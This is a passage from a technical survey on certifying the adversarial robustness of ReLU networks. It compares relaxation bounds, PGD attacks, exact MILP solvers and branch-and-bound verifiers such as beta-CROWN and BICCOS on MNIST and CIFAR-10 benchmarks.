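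Papamichail and colleagues conclude that the worst-case divergence grows exponentially with depth and linearly with the radius of the region. For depth, they use the outputs at the origin to derive a lower bound on the divergence. In that formula, each layer multiplies the errors of earlier layers by its weights and chord slopes. They infer exponential growth when every product of a weight and a chord slope has an absolute value of at least 1. Even then, positive and negative terms can cancel. For example, a matrix whose two rows are both (1, −1) meets the condition, but its square is zero.

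They also measured the divergence on 30 random networks of increasing depth, with weights between −1 and 1. The average divergence rose roughly exponentially with depth, and its ratio to the interval bound on the output rose about linearly. However, they computed the chords for inputs within 0.025 of the origin but drew the test samples from the whole range between −1 and 1, so the averages include many inputs for which the relaxation is not guaranteed to hold.

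The linear growth with radius is an experimental finding. It comes from the average divergence of two small networks, one trained on MNIST and one on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. The geometry of one ReLU makes such growth plausible. If its input ranges from c − r to c + r, with r greater than |c|, the chord is above the ReLU at zero by

(r² − c²)/(2r)

The error approaches r/2 as r grows. For small r, the neuron may be stable and have no error, so the error need not grow linearly at the radii that matter for certification.

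Depth doesn't always increase the error. Tang analyses networks with d neurons per layer, no bias terms and every weight equal to 1/dᵖ. All the error arises in the first layer, because later neurons receive only non-negative inputs and are stable. Each later layer multiplies the error by d¹⁻ᵖ, so with depth the error shrinks towards zero if p is greater than 1 and grows without limit if p is less than 1. But the true output changes by the same factor, so the error relative to the output stays the same.

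None of these rates can be used to predict the relaxation gap on a particular trained network, because the divergence is measured between outputs at one input and the gap between two minima. If the margin were h₁ + 0.1, with h₁ as in the running example, the fully relaxed network would be wrong by 1 at the origin. The triangle LP would still return the exact minimum of 0.1, because h₁ has a positive coefficient and so its chord does not affect the lower bound.

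Tang also shows how a verifier can calculate an upper limit on the gap for a specific network. The limit applies to backward substitution with two parallel lines at each unstable neuron. For each of these neurons, the verifier multiplies the vertical distance between the lines, −ul/(u − l), by the absolute value of the neuron's coefficient during the substitution. The gap is at most the sum of these products. In the running example, h₁ and h₂ each contribute 1 × 1, and their sum of 2 equals the difference between the bound of −1.5 and the true minimum of 0.5.

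## Experiments comparing relaxed bounds with attacks and exact solvers

Many relaxations share the limit described above, but the theorems don't show how much it matters on trained networks. Researchers have measured this by running attacks, relaxations and exact solvers on the same test images.

### The 2019 experiment on MNIST

Salman and colleagues ran the largest of the early comparisons, which took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 machines. They bounded the robust error of small MNIST classifiers in four ways:

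- The PGD attack looked for adversarial examples.
- A mixed-integer solver, using the code of Tjeng and colleagues, looked for exact answers with a time limit of 3,600 seconds.
- The "greedy" bound was Wong and Kolter's single backward pass, with slopes set by a fixed rule.
- The "optimal LP" was the strongest version of the triangle LP, which also solves LPs for the limits of every hidden neuron.

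Solving the optimal LP took most of the computation. For a network of 10,000 neurons, Salman and colleagues estimate that ten images require solving about 100,000 LPs, which would take 11 days at ten seconds per LP. The whole project required around 100 million LPs.

Most of the robust-error results are for one architecture, which has two hidden layers of 100 neurons and was trained in three ways. Ordinary training minimizes cross-entropy on unmodified images. Adversarial training uses images altered by PGD. Relaxation training minimizes Wong and Kolter's upper bound on the worst-case loss. For adversarial and relaxation training, a separate network is trained and tested at each ε. The same ordinarily trained network is tested at every ε.

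| Training | ε | Attack | Mixed-integer solver | Optimal LP | Greedy bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.03 | 4.17% | 4.18% to 5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25% to 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.06% | 10.16% to 13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Ordinary | 0.05 | 53.37% | 53.37% to 94.04% | 97.95% | 99.39% |
| Relaxation | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
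| Relaxation | 0.3 | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

The attack column gives a lower bound on the robust error, and the last two columns give upper bounds. Where the solver's result is a range, the solver ran out of time on some images.

On the adversarially trained network at ε = 0.1, the solver certified 65.63% of the test images and the optimal LP certified 38.41%, so at least 27.22% of the images are robust but the LP failed to certify them. The solver left another 18.12% undecided. If all of those are robust, the LP missed 45.34%. The greedy bound missed a further 9.75% because it doesn't solve the relaxation to its optimum.

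The same subtraction splits every row of the table into three parts, in percentage points:

| Training | ε | Greedy bound instead of optimal LP | Relaxation, at least | Undecided at the time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.03 | 3.36 | 4.26 | 1.60 |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 9.75 | 27.22 | 18.12 |
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 8.70 | 12.93 | 3.32 |
| Ordinary | 0.05 | 1.44 | 3.91 | 40.67 |
| Relaxation | 0.1 | 1.08 | 2.79 | 0 |
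| Relaxation | 0.3 | 6.68 | 0.32 | 0 |

For the ordinary network at ε = 0.05, the solver left nearly all of the gap undecided, so the LP may have missed anywhere from about 4% to 45% of the images. Even the low end, 3.91 points, is large relative to the 5.96% of images that the solver certified. The LP certified 2.05%, about a third as many. At ε = 0.02, where the solver finished on nearly every image, the LP missed between 12.93% and 16.25% of them.

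The undecided share depends on the solver, hardware and time limit used in 2019. Newer branch-and-bound verifiers such as β-CROWN can settle more of these cases. The LP columns will not change in the same way, because they already contain the optimal values of the triangle relaxation.

Salman and colleagues conclude that solving the relaxation optimally doesn't improve the bound enough to close the gap. Their figures support this for the ordinary and adversarially trained networks. For the adversarially trained network at ε = 0.1, the optimal LP removed between 18% and 26% of the greedy bound's excess over the true robust error, depending on how many of the undecided images are actually robust. But for the relaxation-trained network at ε = 0.3, the LP removed 95% of the excess. Salman and colleagues consider this case less useful because the network performs poorly, misclassifying 39.22%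 of the unmodified test images.

### How much depends on the exact solver

An exact solver with a time limit can do worse than a relaxation. Tjeng and colleagues tested three solvers on a convolutional network trained with Wong and Kolter's relaxation at ε = 0.1. Gurobi solved every image and found a robust error of 4.38%. The other two solvers, Cbc and GLPK, are open source. Cbc bounded the error between 4.30% and 4.82%, while GLPK timed out on almost 4% of the images and bounded it between 3.50% and 7.30%. Wong and Kolter's relaxation had already proved an upper bound of 5.82%, so it certified more images than GLPK did.

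The methods can also certify different images. One network, with a single hidden layer of 500 neurons, was trained with a semidefinite relaxation. Using Gurobi with a limit of 1,200 seconds, Tjeng and colleagues placed its robust error between 14.36% and 30.81%. Of the 10,000 test images, the semidefinite relaxation certified 372 on which their solver had timed out. Combining the two sets of certificates lowers the upper bound to 27.09%.

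Tjeng and colleagues then simplified this network by setting its smallest weights to zero, 80% of them in the first layer and 25% in the second, and rescaling the rest. The test error barely changed, from 4.18% to 4.22%, but the solver timed out on only 3.2% of the images instead of 16.5%. It placed the robust error between 15.03% and 18.26%. This suggests that the original network was also robust on many of the images where the solver had timed out, but doesn't prove it, because the simplified network is a different function.

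### Certified radii

Unlike robust error, the smallest adversarial distortion of an image doesn't depend on a chosen ε. A relaxation gives a lower bound on this distortion, called the certified radius. The verifier searches for it by increasing the radius when the certificate succeeds and decreasing it when the certificate fails, until the steps are small. The same search with an attack gives an upper bound, because an adversarial example at some radius proves that the smallest distortion is no larger than that radius.

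Salman and colleagues ran both searches on larger networks, including convolutional ones and one with nine hidden layers of 500 neurons. The optimal LP took so long that they used only ten images from MNIST and ten from CIFAR-10. For a small convolutional network on MNIST, the mean radii were:

| Training | Greedy bound | Optimal LP | Attack | Median gap, LP to attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0150 | 0.0189 | 0.0527 | 61% |
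| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 0.0734 | 0.0859 | 0.1552 | 44% |
| Relaxation, ε = 0.1 | 0.1532 | 0.1608 | 0.2267 | 26% |

The last column shows the gap between the two radii as a percentage of the attack's radius, taking the median over the ten images. Across all the ordinary and adversarially trained MNIST networks, this gap ranged from 33% to 79%, so the LP's certified radius was about 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the attack's. The greedy bound was up to 6.5 times smaller. For the relaxation-trained networks, the LP's radius was 1.2 to 1.4 times smaller.

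On CIFAR-10, the attack's radii were 1.3 to 2.1 times as large as the LP's. Relaxation training didn't consistently produce smaller gaps. For example, the small convolutional network had a median gap of 43% after relaxation training and 25% after adversarial training. Only ten images were tested per dataset, so such differences between individual networks may be due to chance.

Salman and colleagues also tried a faster method, which takes its intermediate bounds from the greedy method and solves only the final LP exactly. On the ordinarily trained network with nine hidden layers of 500 neurons, this raised the mean certified radius by 5%, which is about the resolution of their search. Solving the LPs for all the hidden neurons as well raised it by 33%. Most of the improvement in this deep network therefore came from tighter intermediate bounds.

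Tjeng and colleagues compared certified radii with exact ones, rather than with attacks, on two ordinarily trained MNIST networks. One had two hidden layers and the other three, with 20 neurons per layer. For 100 images, they computed the smallest change that makes the network predict a chosen wrong class, and ran the solver to completion every time. For ℓ∞ changes, the best certified radius from four incomplete methods was on average less than half the true one. The shortfall was larger for the deeper network.

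This result is strong evidence that the relaxations themselves were loose, because it doesn't depend on an attack or a time limit. But the two networks were tiny, with 40 and 60 hidden neurons, and neither was trained to be robust or easy to certify.

### Why a gap to an attack overstates looseness

An attack that misses the worst input makes a relaxation look looser than it is. In terms of margins,

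attack's margin − relaxed minimum = (attack's margin − true minimum) + (true minimum − relaxed minimum)

Only the last difference is the relaxation gap. In the running example, an attack that tried only the centre of the region would find a margin of 2.5. That is 4 above the LP's bound of −1.5, but the relaxation gap is only 2.

Exact solvers make it possible to measure both parts. Tjeng and colleagues settled every MNIST test image for four networks with the same convolutional architecture, each trained with Wong and Kolter's relaxation for a different ε:

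| ε | Attack | Exact robust error | Relaxation's upper bound | Attack's share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% | 5.82% | 16% |
| 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% | 17.50% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% | 35.03% | 25% |
| 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% | 62.49% | 42% |

At ε = 0.4, the attack and relaxation results differ by 23.27 percentage points. The attack missed adversarial examples for 9.76% of the images, and the relaxation failed to certify another 13.51% of the images, which were robust. Someone who had only the attack and relaxation results might blame the relaxation for the whole difference.

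The attack can account for even more of the gap when the relaxation is tight. On the relaxation-trained network of Salman and colleagues at ε = 0.3, the optimal LP's upper bound was 2.88 percentage points above the attack's lower bound. The exact solver showed that 2.56 of those points, or 89%, came from adversarial examples that PGD had missed.

Tjeng and colleagues grouped the vulnerable images by their exact minimum distortion and counted how often PGD found an adversarial example from one random start. It nearly always found one when the minimum distortion was small, but its success rate fell sharply as the minimum approached ε. Their explanation is that an image with a minimum near ε has few adversarial examples inside the region, so few starting points lead PGD to one. More starts would presumably help, but they didn't measure by how much.

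As the search for a minimum radius approaches the true value, the attack has to find adversarial examples that are barely inside the region, where it fails most often. The attack's final radius is therefore too large, and this error accounts for part of the factor of 1.5 to 5. Salman and colleagues did not compute exact radii for those networks, so the size of that part is unknown.

Tjeng and colleagues also point out that someone could exploit this pattern, because a network whose adversarial examples mostly lie at distances just below ε would appear robust under PGD even though it isn't.

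### Measuring looseness with a tighter relaxation

Comparing a relaxation with a tighter one can show that it is loose even when no exact answer is available. Every image that the tighter method certifies is robust, so the number of images that only the tighter method certifies is a lower bound on the number of robust images that the looser method missed.

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues provide such a comparison for their convex hull over a neuron's whole input vector. They took seven networks from a public collection and the first 1,000 test images for each, leaving out those that the network misclassified. They added inequalities from the hull to two existing methods. FastC2V is a version of DeepPoly that replaces some upper lines, and OptC2V adds the inequalities to the triangle LP as cutting planes, in three rounds. The triangle LP was the strong version, with LPs for the hidden neurons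 as well. The table contains the number of images certified on four of the networks:

| Network | ε | DeepPoly | FastC2V | Triangle LP | OptC2V | No attack found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 layers of 100 | 0.026 | 160 | 279 | 201 | 429 | 842 |
| MNIST, 9 layers of 200 | 0.015 | 259 | 392 | 307 | 528 | 911 |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 0.3 | 652 | 691 | 743 | 771 | 831 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 2/255 | 359 | 390 | 373 | 398 | 482 |

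On the first network, OptC2V certified more than twice as many images as the triangle LP. At least 228 images were therefore robust, but even the best possible relaxation of one ReLU at a time could not certify them. A tighter convex relaxation can thus get past the limit found by Salman and colleagues on this network.

FastC2V certified more images than the triangle LP on six of the seven networks and was faster on all seven. On the network with nine layers of 200 neurons, FastC2V took an average of 57 seconds per image, the triangle LP took 2,825 seconds, and OptC2V took 3,451 seconds.

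The last column of the table gives an upper bound on the number of robust images, obtained from gradient attacks with 100 random starts per image on most of the networks and 10 on two of them. On the first network, 413 images have neither a certificate from OptC2V nor a known adversarial example. They may be robust images that the hull relaxation can't certify, or vulnerable ones that the attack missed. On the CIFAR-10 network there are only 84 such images, so any relaxation could certify at most 84 more than OptC2V.

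For the convolutional networks, Tjandraatmadja and colleagues set very small weights to zero before running the LP-based methods, because the LPs had numerical problems. Those methods therefore bounded slightly different networks than DeepPoly and FastC2V did.

### Comparing the outputs of a relaxed network

In 2026, Papamichail and colleagues compared each trained network with the fully relaxed copy described above. Their MNIST network had one hidden layer of 32 neurons and 90% test accuracy. Their Fashion-MNIST network had two hidden layers, of 64 and 32 neurons, and 76% accuracy.

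The experiment used one random image per class and built a relaxed copy of the network for each radius from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. At each radius, it ran the network and its copy on 10,000 random inputs from the region and measured the average difference between their outputs and the share of inputs on which they predicted different classes. This share stayed low up to a threshold that varied by class, then rose steeply. From a radius of about 0.5, it was close to 1 on both networks.

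A certificate depends only on the minimum margin, so this result is less bad for certification than it sounds. Like the average difference, the share describes individual inputs, which were chosen here at random.

A radius of 0.5 is also far beyond the useful range. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, the region of that radius around any image contains the same uniformly grey image. A classifier assigns this image only one class, so it can't be robust at that radius around images from two different classes. MNIST experiments commonly use ε = 0.1, the first step above zero in these measurements.

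Papamichail and colleagues would have needed both the relaxed and the true minimum margins to measure how loose a certificate was. Their networks had at most 96 hidden neurons, so an exact solver could probably have computed the true margins, at least for small radii.

### Which networks have exact answers

The number of neurons is a poor predictor of whether an exact solver will finish. Tjeng and colleagues' largest network was a CIFAR-10 classifier with 107,496 ReLUs, trained with Wong and Kolter's relaxation at ε = 8/255. Their solver timed out on only 0.31% of the test images. Salman and colleagues gave their solver three times as long on an adversarially trained network with 200 hidden neurons, and it left 18% undecided.

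The number of unstable neurons is a better guide, because the solver needs a binary variable only for those. The CIFAR-10 network had about 1,900 unstable neurons per image, less than 2% of the total. Two MNIST networks with the same convolutional architecture and 4,804 ReLUs make the comparison clearer:

| Training at ε = 0.1 | Unstable neurons | Rival classes ruled out early | Mean time | Undecided images |
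|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxation | 121 | 6.6 of 9 | 3.5 seconds | none |
| Adversarial | 546 | 3.1 of 9 | 136 seconds | 3.0% |

The solver also saves time when simple bounds already show that a rival class can't win, as the third column records.

Unstable neurons are also the only source of error in a linear relaxation. Exact solvers therefore tend to finish on networks where relaxations are fairly tight, so averaging over solved cases may make relaxations look better than they generally are. For example, the CIFAR-10 network's robust error is between 77.29% and 77.60%, and the relaxation's upper bound was 78.52%, so at most 1.23% of the images were robust but not certified by the relaxation.

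The same bias can occur among the images of a single network, since the solver is more likely to time out on those with many unstable neurons. For these images, the measurements give only a range. In the adversarial case at ε = 0.1, the LP missed between 27% and 45% of the test images. Running the LP longer could not narrow that range. Narrowing it would take more adversarial examples, a tighter relaxation or a faster exact solver.

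## Experiments with branch and bound under a time limit

Newer exact solvers run branch and bound on graphics processors (GPUs), which can bound thousands of cases at once. If such a solver stops early, the lowest bound among its cases is still valid, so the solver can serve as an incomplete verifier. Wang and colleagues tested β-CROWN this way in 2021. They compared it with methods that use a single relaxation, much tighter than the one β-CROWN applies to each case.

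### Stopped branch and bound against single relaxations

The tests ran on a desktop computer with one 24 GB NVIDIA RTX 3090 GPU. Wang and colleagues stopped β-CROWN after three minutes when they compared bounds. When they compared verified accuracy, they gave two rival branch-and-bound solvers three minutes, and presumably gave β-CROWN the same limit.

The tighter relaxations were SDP-FO, which solves a semidefinite relaxation on a GPU, and kPoly and PRIMA, which add joint constraints on small groups of neurons. The first three rows of the table come from tests on 200 images per network and the last three from tests on 1,000. Each cell gives the verified accuracy and the average time per image:

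| Network | CROWN | SDP-FO | PRIMA | Stopped β-CROWN | No attack found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-A-Adv, MNIST | 1.0%, 0.1 s | 43.4%, over 20 h | 44.5%, 136 s | 70.5%, 21 s | 76.5% |
| CNN-B-Adv, CIFAR-10 | 21.5%, 0.5 s | 32.8%, over 25 h | 38.0%, 344 s | 46.5%, 32 s | 65.0% |
| CNN-A-Mix, CIFAR-10 | 23.5%, 0.4 s | 39.6%, over 25 h | 37.5%, 34 s | 41.5%, 50 s | 53.0% |
| 5×100, MNIST | 16.0%, 0.7 s | – | 51.0%, 159 s | 69.9%, 102 s | 84.2% |
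| ConvSmall, MNIST | 15.8%, 3 s | – | 59.8%, 42 s | 72.7%, 7 s | 73.2% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 24.1%, 1 s | – | 24.8%, 1.7 s | 24.8%, 1.6 s | 24.8% |

The last column gives the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which PGD found no adversarial example, and no sound verifier can verify a larger share.

On CNN-A-Adv, an adversarially trained MNIST network tested at ε = 0.3, CROWN certified two of the 200 images, and branch and bound with a time limit certified 141. PGD found no adversarial example for 153 images, so 12 remained undecided. On CNN-B-Adv, a much larger network, 37 images remained undecided. Its second convolutional layer has 8,192 outputs, compared with 1,568 for CNN-A-Adv.

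Branch and bound had almost no room to improve verified accuracy on the ResNet. CROWN alone came within 0.7 percentage points of the ceiling, and both PRIMA and β-CROWN reached it. The ResNet's low verified accuracy is therefore due to the network itself rather than loose bounds.

On the 5×100 network, Tjandraatmadja and colleagues certified 429 of 1,000 images with OptC2V and left 413 undecided. β-CROWN certified 699, so at least 270 of those 413 images are robust. kPoly certified 441, in an average of 307 seconds. β-CROWN's result is not due to splitting alone, because on the small fully connected networks Wang and colleagues gave 80% of the time budget to a mixed-integer solver, which tightened some of the intermediate bounds before the branching began. They did not use this step on the convolutional networks.

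Wang and colleagues quoted the accuracies that SDP-FO's developers had published, because SDP-FO takes two to three hours per rival class and they estimated that 200 images would take 5,400 GPU hours. The developers must have used a different number of images, since a figure of 43.4% is impossible with 200 images, where each image counts for half a point. That hardly matters for the 27-point difference on CNN-A-Adv, but the choice of images could explain the two-point difference on CNN-A-Mix.

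### Bounds at the cutoff

Verified accuracy records only whether each bound certifies its image. Lower bounds of −0.01 and −50 both leave an image uncertified, although the first limits the worst-case loss to little more than log 2 if there is a single rival class, and the second limits it to about 50.

Wang and colleagues compared the bounds themselves in one experiment. They took 100 random test images for each of two networks, CNN-A-Adv on MNIST and CNN-B-Adv on CIFAR-10, and bounded the margin over the runner-up class. β-CROWN ran for three minutes and SDP-FO for an average of 178 minutes. On all 100 images for both networks, β-CROWN's lower bound was closer than SDP-FO's to the margin found by PGD. The triangle LP gave much looser bounds than either, even with intermediate bounds optimized by α-CROWN.

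They also plotted their bound against time for four images on the MNIST network. On each image, it rose quickly within the three minutes, and faster than the bound from BigM+A.Set, a rival solver with a tighter relaxation. The bounds from SDP-FO, a semidefinite solver, were so low during the same three minutes that they fell outside the plots. When the solver is stopped this early, its bounds are valid but too loose to be useful.

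This is good evidence that stopped branch and bound gives tighter margins than a converged semidefinite relaxation on these two networks. It doesn't directly measure the worst-case loss, because the bounds cover only one of the nine rivals.

### Falling returns

Wang and colleagues also ran β-CROWN with a one-hour limit on three CIFAR-10 networks called Base, Wide and Deep. Each network came with 100 properties, each specifying an image, a value of ε and one rival class. β-CROWN settled more than 90 properties on each network within ten seconds. The rest of the hour added fewer than ten on each, bringing the totals to 97 on Base, 98 on Wide and 100 on Deep.

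The average running time on Base was 118 seconds, but hardly any of the properties took close to that long. If a timeout counts as a full hour, the three unsettled properties took 10,800 of the total 11,823 seconds, and the other 97 averaged about 11 seconds.

Faster hardware has a similarly small effect. With one CPU, β-CROWN explored an average of 7,886 cases per property on Base and left four properties unsettled. With the GPU, it explored 208,018 cases, 26 times as many, and left three unsettled. On Wide, it explored 43 times as many cases with the GPU, and timeouts fell from four to two.

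Doubling explains much of this. Consider a network made of 20 separate copies of the running example, each with its own two inputs, whose margin is the sum of the 20 margins. The true minimum is 20 × 0.5 = 10, and the triangle relaxation gives 20 × (−1.5) = −30. Splitting h₁ in one copy and recomputing the intermediate bounds makes that copy exact, which raises the total by 2. But the verifier has to make this split in every case it has so far, so each gain of 2 doubles the number of cases:

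| Copies split | Cases | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −30 |
| 5 | 32 | −20 |
| 10 | 1,024 | −10 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 0 |
| 16 | 65,536 | 2 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 10 |

The bound grows with the logarithm of the number of cases. A computer that handles 26 times as many cases in the same time gains fewer than five levels of splitting.

In real networks, some neurons matter much more than others, and a branching rule is a heuristic for finding them. BaBSR, a common rule, estimates how much each split would raise the bound. Filtered smart branching (FSB) takes the best few candidates from BaBSR, computes an actual bound for each, and picks the one with the largest improvement. When Wang and colleagues replaced BaBSR with FSB on Base, the timeouts fell from six to three and the average number of cases fell from about 510,000 to 208,000. A good rule also puts the most useful splits first, so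 later splits tend to improve the bound less.

Memory is also a limit on large networks. In these tests, the same GPU processed 4,096 cases at a time for the smaller CIFAR-10 networks, 256 for CNN-B-Adv and only eight for the ResNet.

The order of the search also matters, because the overall bound is the lowest bound of any case. If a verifier splits one copy in the network above and then works only on the case z₁ ≥ 0, it could close that half of the problem, using 32,768 cases, and its overall bound would still be −28, because the other half has been split only once. Working on the case with the lowest bound first would avoid this.

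Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* that the order in which β-CROWN explores cases makes no difference if the search runs to the end, because it has to close the same cases either way. They add that implementations slightly favour depth-first search because it makes memory access more efficient. This is harmless when the only result is "certified" or "unknown", but it can weaken the bound when the search is stopped early.

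### Learning from closed cases

In ordinary branch and bound, a closed case tells the verifier nothing about the open ones. BICCOS, the method that Zhou and colleagues introduced in that paper, turns each closed case into a cutting plane. Suppose that the verifier has proved the margin positive wherever neurons 1 and 3 are both off. In the mixed-integer encoding, where a = 1 means that a neuron is on, any remaining counterexample must satisfy

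a₁ + a₃ ≥ 1

This inequality does not help within the same search tree, because every other case already has neuron 1 or neuron 3 on. BICCOS therefore tries to shorten it by removing the splits that contributed least to the bound, then bounds the case again. If the margin is still positive with only neuron 3 off, then a₃ must be 1 in every other case, which can tighten bounds throughout the tree. The method also grows several small trees before the main search, since a cut from one tree can be useful in another.

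Zhou and colleagues changed the order of the search for the same reason. BICCOS searches the main tree breadth-first because cases near the root involve fewer splits and give more general cuts. As a side effect, this raises the overall bound more evenly. In the preliminary trees, BICCOS expands the cases with the highest bounds first, which closes cases quickly but leaves the lowest bound unchanged.

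The cuts exclude inputs for which the verifier has already proved a positive margin, so a later lower bound covers only the remaining inputs. If that bound is zero or below, it also holds for the excluded inputs, so a solver that stops early can report it for the whole region. A positive bound would prove robustness, but its value might be too high for the whole region.

Zhou and colleagues tested BICCOS on the seven networks from the SDP-FO paper, with a limit of 200 seconds and an NVIDIA H100, a much faster GPU than the one used in 2021. They also reran β-CROWN and tested GCP-CROWN, which takes its cutting planes from a mixed-integer solver. The table gives verified accuracy in percent:

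| Network | β-CROWN, 2021 | β-CROWN, rerun | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS | No attack found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST CNN-A-Adv | 70.5 | 71.0 | 70.5 | 75.5 | 76.5 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv | 44.0 | 45.5 | 48.5 | 49.0 | 50.0 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv-4 | 46.0 | 46.5 | 48.0 | 48.5 | 49.5 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Mix | 41.5 | 42.5 | 47.5 | 48.5 | 53.0 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Mix-4 | 50.5 | 51.0 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 57.5 |
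| CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv | 46.5 | 47.5 | 49.0 | 54.5 | 65.0 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv-4 | 54.0 | 56.0 | 58.5 | 62.0 | 63.5 |

The newer hardware and software certified 14 more of the 1,400 images than the 2021 run did. BICCOS then certified another 68. Using the cases better evidently helped much more than processing them faster.

On the MNIST network, a version of BICCOS without the preliminary trees or the solver's cuts certified 76.5% of the images, which is the ceiling. The 2021 run had left 12 images undecided. If both papers used the same 200 images, as the identical ceilings suggest, all 12 were robust. On CNN-B-Adv, 21 images still have neither a certificate nor a known adversarial example.

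Building the preliminary trees adds about 2 to 10 seconds, and shortening the cuts adds 3 to 20 seconds on hard problems. Zhou and colleagues warn that under a very short limit the cuts may not have time to help. The problem is worse for mixed-integer solvers. On networks for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the commercial solver CPLEX failed to finish even its first LP within 200 seconds, so it never started branching or produced any cuts.

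Zhou and colleagues report problems solved, running times and numbers of cases, and their algorithm returns either "unsat" or "unknown". Their results therefore don't show whether the lower bounds on the margins of the 21 undecided images on CNN-B-Adv are just below zero or far below it.

### Clipping the input region

*Clip-and-Verify*, which Zhou and colleagues published in December 2025, tightens the intermediate bounds during the search. Its "relaxed clipping", described earlier, shrinks the box of inputs. A second method, "complete clipping", instead uses the constraints to tighten the bounds of selected neurons directly.

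To find a lower bound on a neuron's linear function a·x + c under one constraint g·x + h ≤ 0, complete clipping gives the constraint a multiplier β ≥ 0 and maximizes

D(β) = min over the box of [ (a + βg)·x + c + βh ]

For a fixed β, the minimum over the box is given by the formula used in backward substitution. D(β) is piecewise linear, and its slope changes only where a coefficient aᵢ + βgᵢ changes sign. Sorting these points and finding where the slope stops being positive gives the exact maximum. With several constraints, the method adjusts one multiplier at a time, and the bound remains valid after every step by weak duality.

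Zhou and colleagues compared their method with Gurobi's LP solver, stopped after ten iterations. One round took 0.0028 seconds with their method and 2.47 seconds with Gurobi. The mean errors were similar, at 0.00085 and 0.0007. An LP solver can thus be too slow for this purpose even when it is stopped this early.

On the seven networks above, β-CROWN certified 15 more images out of 1,400 with clipping, and BICCOS certified only four more. The gains were larger on bigger networks, where Zhou and colleagues used a time limit of 100 seconds. With clipping, BICCOS certified 131 CIFAR-100 images instead of 121 (upper bound 168) and 144 TinyImageNet images instead of 138 (upper bound 157). Clipping also works for networks without ReLUs. On a small vision transformer, it raised verified accuracy from 59% to 61% and roughly halved the average time on certified images.

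Three other benchmarks have few enough inputs for the verifier to split the input ranges instead of the neurons. They cover neural controllers (lsnc), aircraft collision avoidance (acasxu) and components of computer systems (nn4sys). The two forms of clipping solved the same number of problems on each, but with different amounts of work:

| Benchmark | Cases without clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
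|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | 142.3 million | 92.4 million, 99 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
| acasxu | 7.2 million | 3.1 million, 151 s | 1.5 million, 169 s |
| nn4sys | 4.4 million | 2.7 million, 1,194 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

Reducing the number of cases did not always save much time. On nn4sys, complete clipping needed 20% fewer cases than relaxed clipping but took more than twice as long. In another comparison, the verifier split each case before clipping the two halves separately. This reduced the number of cases by 15% to 28%, but the running time by at most 2%.

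Extra time sometimes keeps helping for days. Zhou and colleagues also verified the stability of a neural controller for a quadrotor drone, with a limit of three days. Without clipping, the verifier ran out of time. Relaxed clipping finished after 58 hours and 2.6 billion cases, so a two-day limit would have left its result "unknown". Complete clipping finished after 22 hours and 1.1 billion cases. For a larger region of starting states, only complete clipping finished, after 29 hours.

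The published comparisons, like those for BICCOS, give the number of problems solved, the times and the number of cases. When the verifier splits inputs, it also clips away parts of the region where it has already proved the property. The bound when time runs out would therefore again be valid for the whole region only if it is zero or below.

### One tight relaxation or many splits

In the network with 20 copies, a tight relaxation works better than splitting with the triangle relaxation. The semidefinite relaxation of each copy has a minimum of about −0.33, so the total is about −6.6. With the triangle relaxation, the verifier needs 4,096 cases to get a better bound. The convex hull over each neuron's whole input vector gives the exact minimum of 10 without any splits, while the triangle relaxation needs more than a million cases.

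The networks in the 2021 tests mostly favoured splitting. On three of the CIFAR-10 networks, β-CROWN and PRIMA had similar average running times, which allows a comparison at roughly equal time:

| Network | PRIMA | Stopped β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| CNN-A-Adv | 41.5%, 4.8 s | 44.0%, 5.8 s |
| CNN-A-Adv-4 | 45.0%, 4.9 s | 46.0%, 5.6 s |
| CNN-A-Mix-4 | 48.5%, 7.0 s | 50.5%, 5.9 s |

The differences are between two and five images out of 200. PRIMA also had a GPU and 20 CPUs, while β-CROWN had one CPU. Splitting certifies more images here, but its lead is much smaller than on the MNIST network, where β-CROWN certified 26 percentage points more than PRIMA in less than a sixth of the time.

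Under a time limit, branch and bound can also certify fewer images than a single relaxation. On CNN-A-Mix, Wang and colleagues stopped two branch-and-bound solvers other than β-CROWN after three minutes. Xu and colleagues' Fast-and-Complete certified 33.0% of the images, and BigM+A.Set certified 30.0%. PRIMA certified 37.5% with a single relaxation, and took less time on average than either. Fast-and-Complete doesn't fully use the split constraints, so each of its splits improves the bounds less than in β-CROWN, which certified 41.5%.

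A verifier can also combine the two approaches by using a tighter relaxation for each case it explores. With a one-hour limit, A.Set, which uses the hull over each neuron's input vector, explored an average of 12,005 cases on the Base network and timed out on 7% of the properties. β-CROWN with the same branching rule explored 509,609 cases and timed out on 6%. On Wide, both timed out on 3%, although β-CROWN explored almost 100 times as many cases. In this comparison, the tighter bounds almost exactly made up for exploring fewer cases. The A.Set figures come from its developers' own tests, so differences in hardware may also have affected the results.

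MN-BaB, which uses multi-neuron constraints during branch and bound, did somewhat worse than β-CROWN in the comparison by Zhou and colleagues. On CNN-A-Mix, it certified 35.0% of the images with a limit of 600 seconds, while β-CROWN certified 42.5% in 200 seconds. β-CROWN also led by 0.5 to 3 points on the three other networks with results for MN-BaB. BICCOS and GCP-CROWN did better than both, probably because all the cases share their cuts, so the verifier doesn't have to derive new constraints for each one.

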